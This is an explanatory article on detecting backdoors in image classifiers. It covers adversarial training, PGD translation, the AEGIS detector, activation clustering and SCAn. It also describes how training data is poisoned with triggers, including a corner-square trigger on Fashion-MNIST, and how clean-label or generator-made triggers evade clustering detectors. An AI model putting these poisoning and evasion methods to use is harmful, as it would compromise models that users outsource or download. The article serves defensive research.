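# Adversarially translated images as a test of what a classifier has learned for each class

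## Background: hidden features, adversarial training and backdoors

An image classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. One way to examine what it has learned for a class is to alter ordinary pictures, in small steps computed from the classifier, until it assigns them to that class. Researchers call the results translated images. If the classifier has learned several different things for the class, the translated images may also be of several kinds.

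Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) provides an example. It contains 70,000 greyscale product photographs from the online shop Zalando, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes with 6,000 training images each. Class 7 is "Sneaker". Suppose someone picks 600 training images at random from all the classes, puts a small square in the bottom right corner of each, and labels them all "Sneaker". About one image in eleven under that label now has the square, and most of those don't show a sneaker. A classifier trained on this data will recognise ordinary sneakers, but it will also label a handbag with the square "Sneaker". *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) tests AEGIS, its detector for such tampering, on classifiers trained on data of this kind.

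The "Sneaker" class in this example is a mixture, meaning that its training examples come from two distributions of images with different contents. Can someone who has the trained classifier, but has never seen an image with the square, find out that the class includes two kinds of images?

### From pixels to a loss

The classifiers at issue are neural networks, which compute their answer in layers. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the input $a_0 = x$ is the image written out as a list of pixel values (784 of them for Fashion-MNIST), and each hidden layer turns the previous list into a new one:

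$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, L.$$

The weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of $a_i$ are the layer's activations, and the activations of the last hidden layer, $a_L$, form the image's feature vector. One more weighted sum, $w_{L+1}a_L + b_{L+1}$, gives a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The small network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits computes ten class scores from 512 features.

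Each score is a weighted sum of the features in $a_L$, so very different feature vectors can produce the same high score for "Sneaker". A real shoe might get that score through features for soles and laces, and a handbag with the square through a feature that shoes hardly activate. Both images get the same label, so a method for telling them apart could examine $a_L$ instead.

There is some direct evidence that such tampering leaves separate marks inside a network. When Gu and colleagues tampered with a traffic-sign detector, they found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the planted pattern was in the picture. The pattern did not affect the layer's other neurons. But two more hidden layers follow that one, so the finding does not establish what the final feature vector looks like.

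Training uses a measure of error, the loss $L(x, y)$, which is small when the network gives high probability to the correct label $y$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training algorithm changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

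### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The same calculus can be applied to the pixels while the weights are held fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. By following this gradient, an attacker can usually find an adversarial example, which is an image that the network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. The difference can be too small for a person to notice.

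The standard tool for finding such images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered version after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, typically those no larger than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Each step changes the pixels to raise the loss. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest permitted image. Translation uses the same procedure, but reverses the sign and replaces $y$ with a different label, so that each step pushes the image towards that label's class.

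This vulnerability follows from what ordinary training optimises. A standard model is one whose weights minimise the expected loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(x,y)\right].$$

Nothing in this expression concerns images that lie near the training data without belonging to it. A robust model minimises a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

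To do well on this second objective, a classifier must label each image and every permitted alteration of it correctly, since only the worst alteration counts. For example, it must still recognize a sneaker after any change an opponent is allowed to make.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it. At each training step, PGD searches for an alteration of each image in the batch that gives a high loss, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues argue that this approximation is good. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They concede that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

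Soremekun and colleagues trained their robust models with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a change of under 2 percent of the range at every pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image, or half the range at one pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, attacks within this limit cut the standard model's test accuracy from 94.42 to 0.01 percent, and the robust model's from 90.28 to 68.64 percent. The drops were much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, from 91.43 to 76.29 percent for the standard model and from 91.99 to 90.91 percent for the robust one. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and how much of it adversarial training adds depends a good deal on the dataset. Across all their datasets, training the robust models took about 25 hours on average, against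 just under one hour for the standard models.

Adversarial training matters here mainly for its effect on which features a model uses, rather than for the resistance to attack it provides. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) describes it as a way to keep a model from relying on imperceptible features. If no tiny change can alter the prediction, any change that does must be larger, and in practice it tends to be one that a person can see and recognise. Pushing an image towards "Sneaker" on a standard model may produce what looks like faint noise, but on a robust model it tends to produce visible characteristics of the class, so the result is worth inspecting.

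### Backdoors

The corner square in the opening example is a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model, usually through poisoned training data, so that any input carrying the trigger goes to a class of the attacker's choosing, the target class. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, describe the stamping of a trigger onto an image $x$ by a mask $m$, equal to 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $p$:

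$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker applies $T$ to a sample of training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains as usual.

The attack can work with few poisoned images and a small trigger. Soremekun and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the training images with a square that covered less than 1 percent of the picture, which is fewer than eight pixels in Fashion-MNIST. After adversarial training, the model classified 96.26 percent of test images containing the square as "Sneaker". This slightly overstates the attack's effect, because a tenth of those images were sneakers to begin with. The model's accuracy on clean images was 91.83 percent, compared with 91.99 percent for a model trained without poison.

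Backdoors are hard to notice because trained models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out images, which do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of source and target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

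Adversarial training need not remove a backdoor, even though it trains the model to ignore small changes. A poisoned handbag enters the average in the robust objective with the label "Sneaker", so the inner maximum penalises any small change that would move it out of the sneaker class. Training therefore makes the backdoor robust too. The model also does not learn to ignore the square, at least against the dark background of these photographs, because turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of distance 1, twice the budget.

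Backdoors and adversarial examples are easily confused because both end in a wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, classifies backdoors as backdoor poisoning and adversarial examples as evasion. An adversarial example is made for one input after training and exploits a weakness that nobody planted. An attacker creates a backdoor by interfering with training, after which a single trigger can work on nearly any input.

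Some backdoors differ from the corner-square example. In the "clean-label" attacks that Li and colleagues survey, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The class would then contain sneakers with and without the square, a much less obvious mixture than sneakers and handbags. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) covers attacks in which a second model generates the trigger and keeps the poisoned images close to natural ones in the victim's feature space. Such attacks work directly against any method that looks for separate groups of features. Soremekun and colleagues explicitly assume that the target class's poisoned inputs form a distribution distinct from its clean ones.

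### Why a planted backdoor makes a good test

Most methods for looking inside a network are hard to check because the right answer is unknown. If a method suggests that an ordinary classifier has learned two distributions for its "Sneaker" class, nobody can say for certain whether it has. An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows that the second distribution is there, which images belong to it and what the trigger looks like. A classifier trained on the same data without the poison serves as the control.

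Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make this case for interpretability tools in general. They planted twelve backdoors (which they call trojans) in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and checked which tools could help uncover them. Sixteen tools for highlighting the influential parts of an image mostly struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger, even on images that contained it.

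Backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues point out. In the same experiment, their four patch triggers worked on 92 to 98 percent of validation images. When they relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, these objects worked as triggers only 31 to 43 percent of the time, although they had poisoned about twice as large a share of the data. Accidental faults are probably more like these object triggers than the patches. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a contest built on the same benchmark, accordingly treats trojans as a "basic sanity check". A probe that cannot find a planted square in the sneaker class is unlikely to find subtler faults, but finding the square is only weak evidence that it would find them.

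### Who would use the probe, and what they hold

The intended user did not train the model. Soremekun and colleagues assume a user who has a dataset and wants a robust classifier but lacks the hardware or expertise to train one. This is plausible, since robust training takes 25 times as long as usual. The user sends the data to an outside company. The company, or someone inside it, adds poisoned images to its copy and returns a model that passes the accuracy check. Gu and colleagues describe a second route, in which the user downloads a model from a public repository and adapts it.

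In the first scenario, the user has the model with all its weights, the clean training images, and clean test images. The probe needs the weights because it uses gradients and feature vectors, which a user who could only submit images and read labels could not access directly. The user has no poisoned examples. Some earlier detectors compare the features of clean and poisoned training images, but an attacker has no reason to provide the poisoned ones. The user also does not know the shape of the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

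Gu and colleagues give their attacker even more freedom, including setting the weights by hand. A backdoor made that way would not leave a mixture of two distributions in any training set. AEGIS assumes that the attacker uses the more usual method, poisoning the training data. Its user starts with clean pictures and has to find evidence of the second distribution in the trained model.

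## How a clean image is translated into another class

Translating a picture of a handbag into a "Sneaker" is a minimisation problem, which Soremekun and colleagues write as

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y).$$

Here $x_0$ is the seed image, $y$ is the chosen class and $L$ is the loss, which is lowest when the predicted probability of $y$ is highest. The condition $\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ keeps the new image within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed. For each class, AEGIS does this with 500 seeds picked at random from the clean training images. The seeds can have any label, so about 50 of the 500 seeds for "Sneaker" will already be sneakers.

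PGD only approximates the minimum. It starts at the seed, takes a fixed number of steps to reduce the loss, and returns the final image. The result therefore depends on the seed, the step size and the number of steps as well as on the classifier.

### The loop

For a budget in Euclidean distance, one pass of PGD from the current image $x^t$ to the next image $x^{t+1}$ goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $g = \nabla_x L(x^t, y)$.
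2. Take a step of length $\alpha$ against it: $z = x^t - \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
3. If $z$ is further than $\varepsilon$ from the seed, pull it back along the straight line to the seed, replacing it with $x_0 + \varepsilon\,(z-x_0)/\|z-x_0\|_2$.
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1. The result is $x^{t+1}$.

This step differs slightly from Mądry and colleagues' sign-function step, which moves every pixel by the same amount. Here the whole step has length $\alpha$, and the pixels with the largest gradients move the most. Dividing by $\|g\|_2$ also keeps the steps at full length when the gradient is tiny, which happens once the classifier assigns the new label a probability near 1. Translation can therefore keep strengthening the features of a class long after the label has changed. The final clipping cannot make the image exceed the budget, because the seed's pixels lie between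 0 and 1 and clipping only moves a pixel closer to its seed value.

*Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, in the robustness library's documentation, includes code for these operations. Soremekun and colleagues used this library to train their models. The code performs gradient ascent, so translation needs the opposite sign.

A two-pixel image is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes the score $s = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ and gives "Sneaker" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-(1-p)(3, -4)$. For the seed $(0.2, 0.9)$ the score is $-3$, the probability is 0.047 and the loss is 3.05. The gradient is about $(-2.86, 3.81)$, with length 4.76, so dividing by the length gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step leads to

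$$(0.2,\,0.9) - 0.5\,(-0.6,\,0.8) = (0.5,\,0.5),$$

where the loss is 0.97. With a budget too large to matter, the first three steps are:

| Step | Pixels | Distance from seed | Probability of "Sneaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.047 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.378 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.881 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.20 | 0.953 |

The third step would have reached $(1.1, -0.3)$, which is not a valid image, so clipping moved it to $(1, 0)$. Further steps change nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the procedure would have stopped at $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the classifier still does not classify as a sneaker. With $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the projection would have pulled the second step back to $(0.65, 0.30)$, where the probability is 0.68. The limit $\varepsilon$ has no effect above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, because no two valid two-pixel images are further apart than that.

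This classifier is linear, so its gradient points the same way everywhere, and with enough steps every seed would end at $(1, 0)$. A neural network's gradient changes direction from image to image, so different seeds can end in different places, and 500 translated images can be more informative than one.

### One robust classifier for many tasks

Santurkar and colleagues developed the method for image synthesis, not for security. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that if an image is changed until a robust classifier mislabels it, visible characteristics of the wrong class appear. Santurkar and colleagues used this effect for tasks that normally require specially trained generative networks. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on each dataset with default settings, and did everything else by taking gradient steps on the input.

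To generate varied images of a class, they needed varied starting points, because PGD is deterministic. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the real images of the class, drew random seeds from it, and pushed each seed towards the class. They suggest that a mixture of several normal distributions per class might capture its different modes better. If so, the seeds partly determine which kinds of image come out. This could matter when the seeds are clean photographs and the aim is to find a trigger that none of them contains.

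For inpainting, the repair of an image with a damaged region, they added a penalty for changes elsewhere:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the damaged region and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The classifier's gradient fills the gap with something that suits the class.

For horse-to-zebra translation, they trained a classifier on only those two animals and changed images of horses in 80 steps towards "zebra", which added stripes to the horses. This also worked with a model trained on all of ImageNet, so the classifier doesn't have to be made for the pair, though it must have learned stripes. When they trained the horse–zebra classifier with a different distance measure, the translation changed the background instead.

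Santurkar and colleagues report two measures of how closely their generated images resemble real ones, with conflicting results. The Inception Score is high when a separate, already trained classifier is confident about each image and its labels cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, the best generative network they compared, and 331.9 for real training images. On CIFAR-10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22 and the real images' 11.2. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the separate classifier's features for generated and real images, and lower is better. On ImageNet it was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN.

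Santurkar and colleagues attribute the conflict to their images being essentially adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so the separate classifier is likely to be very confident about them, which raises the Inception Score. This seems right, and it makes FID the better guide to realism. By FID, the images are much further from real photographs than BigGAN's, even though a person can tell what they show.

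Neither Inception Score nor FID was designed to test whether the translated sneakers include every kind of "Sneaker" the classifier has learned. A generator that produced a single convincing picture for each class could get an excellent Inception Score. FID gets worse when variety is missing, but odd textures could also make it worse. Both results also come from images generated from random seeds, and photographs of other objects might translate better or worse.

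High classification accuracy turns out not to be necessary. The ImageNet model behind these pictures labelled only 45 percent of images correctly.

### Why the changes are recognisable

Researchers call a model's gradients "perceptually aligned" when following them changes an image in ways that make sense to a person. Adversarially trained models tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, while standard models tend not to.

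A made-up example shows how adversarial training can have this effect. Suppose photographs of sneakers have a faint texture that other photographs lack, which changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.02. A person would not notice the texture, but a standard model can use it. If adding texture raises the probability of "Sneaker" more per unit of distance than drawing a shoe does, the gradient will mostly add texture. The texture amounts to a distance of $0.02 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.56$, so an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can remove nearly all of it from a sneaker or add nearly all of it to a handbag. A model that relied on the texture would do badly under adversarial training. Drawing a white sole across 30 dark pixels takes a distance of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, far more than the adversary can undo. Adversarial training therefore favours features like the sole, and the gradient can only point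 towards features the model uses.

If this account is correct, other ways of making a classifier robust should also align its gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found aligned gradients with randomized smoothing, which labels an image by combining the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of it. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that alignment is a general property of robust classifiers, not as proof. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the converse by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. These classifiers resisted adversarial attacks significantly better, and more alignment brought more robustness. Together, these results make it unlikely that alignment is specific to PGD training.

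Too much robustness can make alignment worse. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares model gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of real images, which statisticians call the score (unrelated to class scores). On CIFAR-10, the gradients resembled this direction in moderately robust models that were both accurate and "off-manifold" robust, meaning relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from natural images. The gradients of weakly robust and excessively robust models were not aligned. On a reduced-size ImageNet, excessive robustness also reduced accuracy.

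No such comparison exists for the robust models in the AEGIS experiments, but their accuracy is some evidence that they are not too robust. The robust Fashion-MNIST model was about as accurate as the standard one, and the robust CIFAR-10 model was about four percentage points less accurate.

Even an ideal classifier would not translate a handbag into a typical sneaker. If its probabilities were exactly right, Bayes' rule would give

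$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The first term on the right moves the image towards what is common among sneakers, and the second moves it away from what is common among all the photographs. Their sum therefore moves the image towards whatever sets sneakers apart from the other products, and the result may be an exaggerated sneaker unlike any real one. Soremekun and colleagues describe translated images as exaggerating the features of the class, which is consistent with the poor FID on ImageNet.

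### Similar techniques

Translation uses the same calculation that produces a small adversarial perturbation. In the robustness library, the user sets a target class, a budget, a step size and a number of steps, and the two uses differ mainly in the budget. An attacker picks a small budget $\varepsilon$ so that a person still sees a handbag, while translation uses a larger one because the handbag is supposed to change.

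Activation maximisation also uses gradient ascent, but it usually starts from noise and seeks a picture that produces a high class score or strongly activates a single unit inside the network. Santurkar and colleagues note that on standard models researchers have had to combine it with regularisers or with assumptions about what natural images look like. The result is usually a prototype of the class. A prototype of "Sneaker" would probably show either an ordinary shoe or a corner square, so one picture could not reveal that the class contains both. Translation starts from hundreds of different photographs in the hope that some will produce the shoe and others the square. Santurkar and colleagues' generation method falls between the two, since it starts from random seeds that have the average colours and layout of the class.

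Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, is the main rival as a way of finding backdoors. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes the existing methods as a search for the smallest trigger that flips a whole set of images. With the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that describe how an attacker stamps a trigger, a typical objective is

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_i L\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p,\; y\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

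All the images $x_i$ share one mask and one pattern, and the last term keeps the mask small. Translation gives each seed its own change and does not penalise the size of that change. It is therefore less suited to recovering the exact trigger, but it does not assume that the trigger is small or has the same shape on every image. Some methods share features of both approaches. *SmoothInv*, the method in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), first makes the classifier robust through smoothing, then recovers a working backdoor from a single image without a mask.

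Reconstructing triggers is a less reliable way to find backdoors in robust models, because a patch that flips most images to one class is not in itself evidence of a backdoor there. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) show this in *AEGIS*, an earlier version of their paper. They took a robust CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor in a class other than "Frog", masked a square of 12 by 12 pixels in ten random images, and used inpainting to fill it for the class "Frog". When they pasted the resulting patches onto 100 other random images, the model classified up to 84 percent of them as "Frog". On a standard model with the same kind of backdoor, none became "Frog". However, the patches covered about 14 percent of the picture, while the real trigger covered less than 1 percent. Reconstruction methods look for unusually small triggers, so the experiment does not rule out that they could distinguish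 such a patch from a real trigger.

The usual methods for turning horses into zebras rely on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The FID values suggest that GANs give more realistic results than translation by gradient steps. But a GAN would not help the user Soremekun and colleagues have in mind, who has only clean training data. A GAN trained on that data would turn handbags into clean sneakers whatever the suspect classifier had learned. Translation by gradient steps uses only the suspect classifier to decide what to change.

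### The budgets in AEGIS

Soremekun and colleagues use a much larger budget for translation than for adversarial training. For training, they set $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and take 20 steps of length 1.5. Each step is three times as long as the budget, so it always overshoots and the projection brings the image back within the budget. For translation, they set $\varepsilon$ to 100 on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and to 500 on CIFAR-10.

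If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the translation budgets never come into play. Two images are furthest apart when they differ by 1 at every pixel, and the distance is then the square root of the number of pixel values:

$$\sqrt{28 \times 28} = 28, \qquad \sqrt{32 \times 32 \times 3} \approx 55.4.$$

The budget of 100 for the grey images is about 3.6 times the first maximum, and the budget of 500 for the colour images of CIFAR-10 is about 9 times the second. The projection in the PGD loop therefore never changes the image, and clipping is the only remaining restriction. For the same reason, the paper's test of budgets from 60 to 140 on the grey images compared equivalent settings.

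The conclusion depends on the pixel scale, and the evidence points to a scale from 0 to 1. If values ran from 0 to 255, the greatest possible distances would be 7,140 and about 14,100, and both budgets would be fairly tight. But a training budget of 0.5 would then equal 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1, far too little to explain how attacks within that budget cut the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy almost to zero. The robustness library, which Soremekun and colleagues used for training and very likely for translation, also clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

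Setting an oversized $\varepsilon$ is a convenient way to switch the limit off, and the library's documentation gives an example with $\varepsilon = 1000$ on CIFAR-10. Santurkar and colleagues chose smaller values, and whether an image could reach the limit depended on the task and the dataset. To generate ImageNet images, they took 60 steps of length 1 with $\varepsilon = 40$, so the projection could take effect. For CIFAR-10 images, they took 60 steps of length 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 30$, which is exactly as far as the steps can reach. For the horse–zebra classifier, they took 80 steps of length 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 60$, so no image could move further than 40. Among their translation settings, only the one for the full ImageNet model, 80 steps of length 1 with $\varepsilon = 60$, allowed an image to reach the limit.

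Without a working limit, the formula at the start no longer describes what happens. Every seed has the same permitted set, all valid images, so the problem no longer depends on the seed. An exact solver could return the same lowest-loss image for all 500 seeds, leaving nothing to cluster. Any variety in the translated images arises because where PGD stops depends on where it starts.

The step size and the number of steps therefore limit how far the image can move, although the budget appears to set that limit. The translated image remains mostly a handbag after a few short steps, but little of the handbag may remain after many long ones. Soremekun and colleagues' table of detection parameters lists $\varepsilon$ and the settings for t-SNE and mean shift, but not the step size or the number of steps. If they reused the training values, an image could move a distance of up to 30, which is enough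 to cross the whole space of Fashion-MNIST images but only a little over half of the greatest distance on CIFAR-10. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess both values, and their choice could affect the number of clusters.

Adversarial training protects the classifier's answers within 0.5 of the training images, but a translated image may end up dozens of times further away. The robust objective doesn't imply that the gradients stay meaningful that far out, though there is empirical evidence that they do. Santurkar and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 0.5, and they generated images with an Inception Score of 7.5 using changes of up to 60 times that size.

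## Why translated images might show how many distributions a class has

AEGIS depends on a claim about what a classifier retains from its training. According to Soremekun and colleagues, a robust model that learns a class from a mixture of input distributions will learn a separate feature representation for each of them, while a class with only one kind of training image gets only one. The density of a class $y$ with two parts is

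$$p(x\mid y)=\pi_1\,p_1(x)+\pi_2\,p_2(x),$$

where the weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ add up to one. For the poisoned "Sneaker" class in the opening example, $p_1$ describes ordinary sneakers and $p_2$ describes products of all kinds with a square in the corner. The weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, because 6,000 of the 6,600 images are clean.

The user has only clean images, so something has to reveal $p_2$ from the model alone. Soremekun and colleagues "posit" that translated images will include some from every distribution in the mixture, provided that the seeds come from an "appropriate" distribution. They don't prove this or define "appropriate", and they describe their findings as strictly empirical. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

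1. The training images of the class come from a mixture of distinct parts.
2. The last hidden layer keeps these parts apart.
3. Translation from varied seeds produces images of every part.
4. The clusters in the features of the translated images correspond to the parts.

An experimenter who plants a backdoor by poisoning the data makes the class a mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whether clusters correspond to the parts of a mixture depends largely on the clustering method, and on whether a class with only one part can also produce several clusters. The second and third premises concern the network. There is a good deal of evidence that the last hidden layer separates poisoned images from clean ones, but much less that translation reaches both.

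### Features of real poisoned images

Training does not require a network to keep the parts of a class apart. The network could map shoes and stamped handbags to the same feature vector and classify the training data equally well.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) stamped a small pattern on some handwritten digits and labelled each one as the next digit, so that a stamped 5 was labelled 6. They trained a network on the resulting dataset, collected the last-hidden-layer activations of all the images in a class, and reduced them to ten dimensions. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide the activations into two groups. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the two groups matched the true division into clean and stamped images with 99.97 percent accuracy.

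The same procedure applied to the raw pixels was right only 58.6 percent of the time, which is worse than calling every image clean. With 33 percent poisoned, its accuracy rose to 90.8 percent, still well below the result from the activations. So clean and stamped digits are much easier to tell apart in the network's activations than in the pixels. Chen and colleagues also separated the two groups perfectly for traffic signs with a sticker and for film reviews with an added signature.

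K-means with two centres always returns two groups, so these accuracies don't show that anyone could have discovered the number of groups from the features. The silhouette score is a better measure for that. It compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and it approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Over the ten classes that Chen and colleagues list, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without. For the class of warning signs it was 0.09 in both cases. They also had little success with the gap statistic, a standard way of choosing between one cluster and two. Even with the poisoned images available, it was harder to establish that the class needed dividing than to divide it correctly.

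Chen and colleagues attribute the separation to the features the network needs to distinguish clean 5s from clean 6s. A stamped 5 still looks like a 5, so these features remain active when it appears under the label "6". To test the method on a more varied class, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with stamped 4s, 5s and 6s. The stamped digits had features close to those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s, and k-means separated them from the rest of the class with 99.9 percent accuracy. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separate from one another, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the network never had to tell them apart.

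Like the poisoned "Sneaker" class, the merged class is a mixture, but the last hidden layer does not separate its ordinary digits nearly as well. Soremekun and colleagues' claim therefore seems too strong if it covers every mixture, including natural subgroups within a class. It is more plausible when something else leads the network to distinguish the parts, as when the poisoned images come from other classes.

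However, the source class cannot be the whole explanation. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022) plots the features of CIFAR-10 images under five attacks using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. In every plot, the poisoned images form their own cluster. Two of the attacks are clean-label attacks, which poison only images of the target class. A difference in source class could not have separated those images from the clean ones, so the trigger must have contributed.

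For the three attacks that changed labels, the cluster of poisoned images was divided into ten smaller clusters, one for each original class. This makes it hard to count distributions. A poisoned class could reasonably have two parts, images with the trigger and images without it, or eleven, if the images with the trigger are counted separately by original class. The data don't determine which count is correct, and a clustering method can give either one depending on how finely it divides the points.

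Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) give a wider set of plots in *MDTD*, a paper on detecting triggered inputs. For each pairing of five datasets with six kinds of trigger, they compared 200 clean images of the target class with 200 triggered images that the network assigned to that class. Most of the 30 plots show two clearly separate groups, but one kind of trigger gave less separation on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

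Interpreting these plots depends on the viewer's judgement, but Rajabi and colleagues also estimated a radius for each image, which measures how much random noise the image can take before the network changes its answer. For clean CIFAR-10 images the average radius was 0.015, while for triggered images it ranged from 0.308 to 0.893 across the six triggers. The network's answer is therefore much more stable for triggered images than for clean ones, even though it gives both the same label. Across the five datasets, triggered images had a smaller radius than clean images only for the trigger that separated poorly on GTSRB (0.239 compared with 0.308).

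### When the trigger depends on the rest of the image

In most of these experiments, the trigger works on nearly any image. Tang, Wang and colleagues found in *Demon in the Variant* (2019) that such triggers dominate the features. When they put the trigger on pictures that belonged to none of the classes, their backdoored traffic-sign models assigned at least 98.7 percent of them to the target class. The network seems to have learned the trigger as a separate basis for assigning the label, which is roughly what Soremekun and colleagues need.

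A backdoor can also be made to work only on images from certain source classes. The network then has to use the trigger and the rest of the image together, and Tang and colleagues found that the features of triggered images became mixed with those of clean images from the target class. On traffic signs, at a threshold that caught 95 percent of the poisoned classes, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged none of the clean classes for ordinary backdoors but 77.5 percent of them for these selective ones. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate rose from zero to 21.1 percent.

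The information was still in the last hidden layer, though. Tang and colleagues recovered it with a detector called SCAn, which models the feature vector of an image $x$ from class $t$ as

$$R(x)=\mu_t+\varepsilon.$$

The vector $\mu_t$ represents the identity of the class, such as "stop sign", and $\varepsilon$ represents variation within it, such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class and estimates its covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$ from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then tests whether the features fit one normal distribution centred on $\mu_t$, or two with the same covariance but different centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. At the same 95 percent detection rate, its false-alarm rate for the selective backdoors was 0.15 percent on traffic signs and zero on CIFAR-10.

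A made-up example with two features shows how SCAn can find groups that k-means misses. Suppose clean images average $-1$ on the first feature and triggered images average $+1$, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the second feature, both groups have the same average and a standard deviation of 5. The first feature separates the groups almost perfectly, since their centres are eight standard deviations apart. But k-means divides the images to minimise their squared distances to the cluster centres, so it splits them along the second feature, where the spread is much larger, and mixes the groups. SCAn measures every difference relative to the usual variation within a class, so it would give the first feature far more weight.

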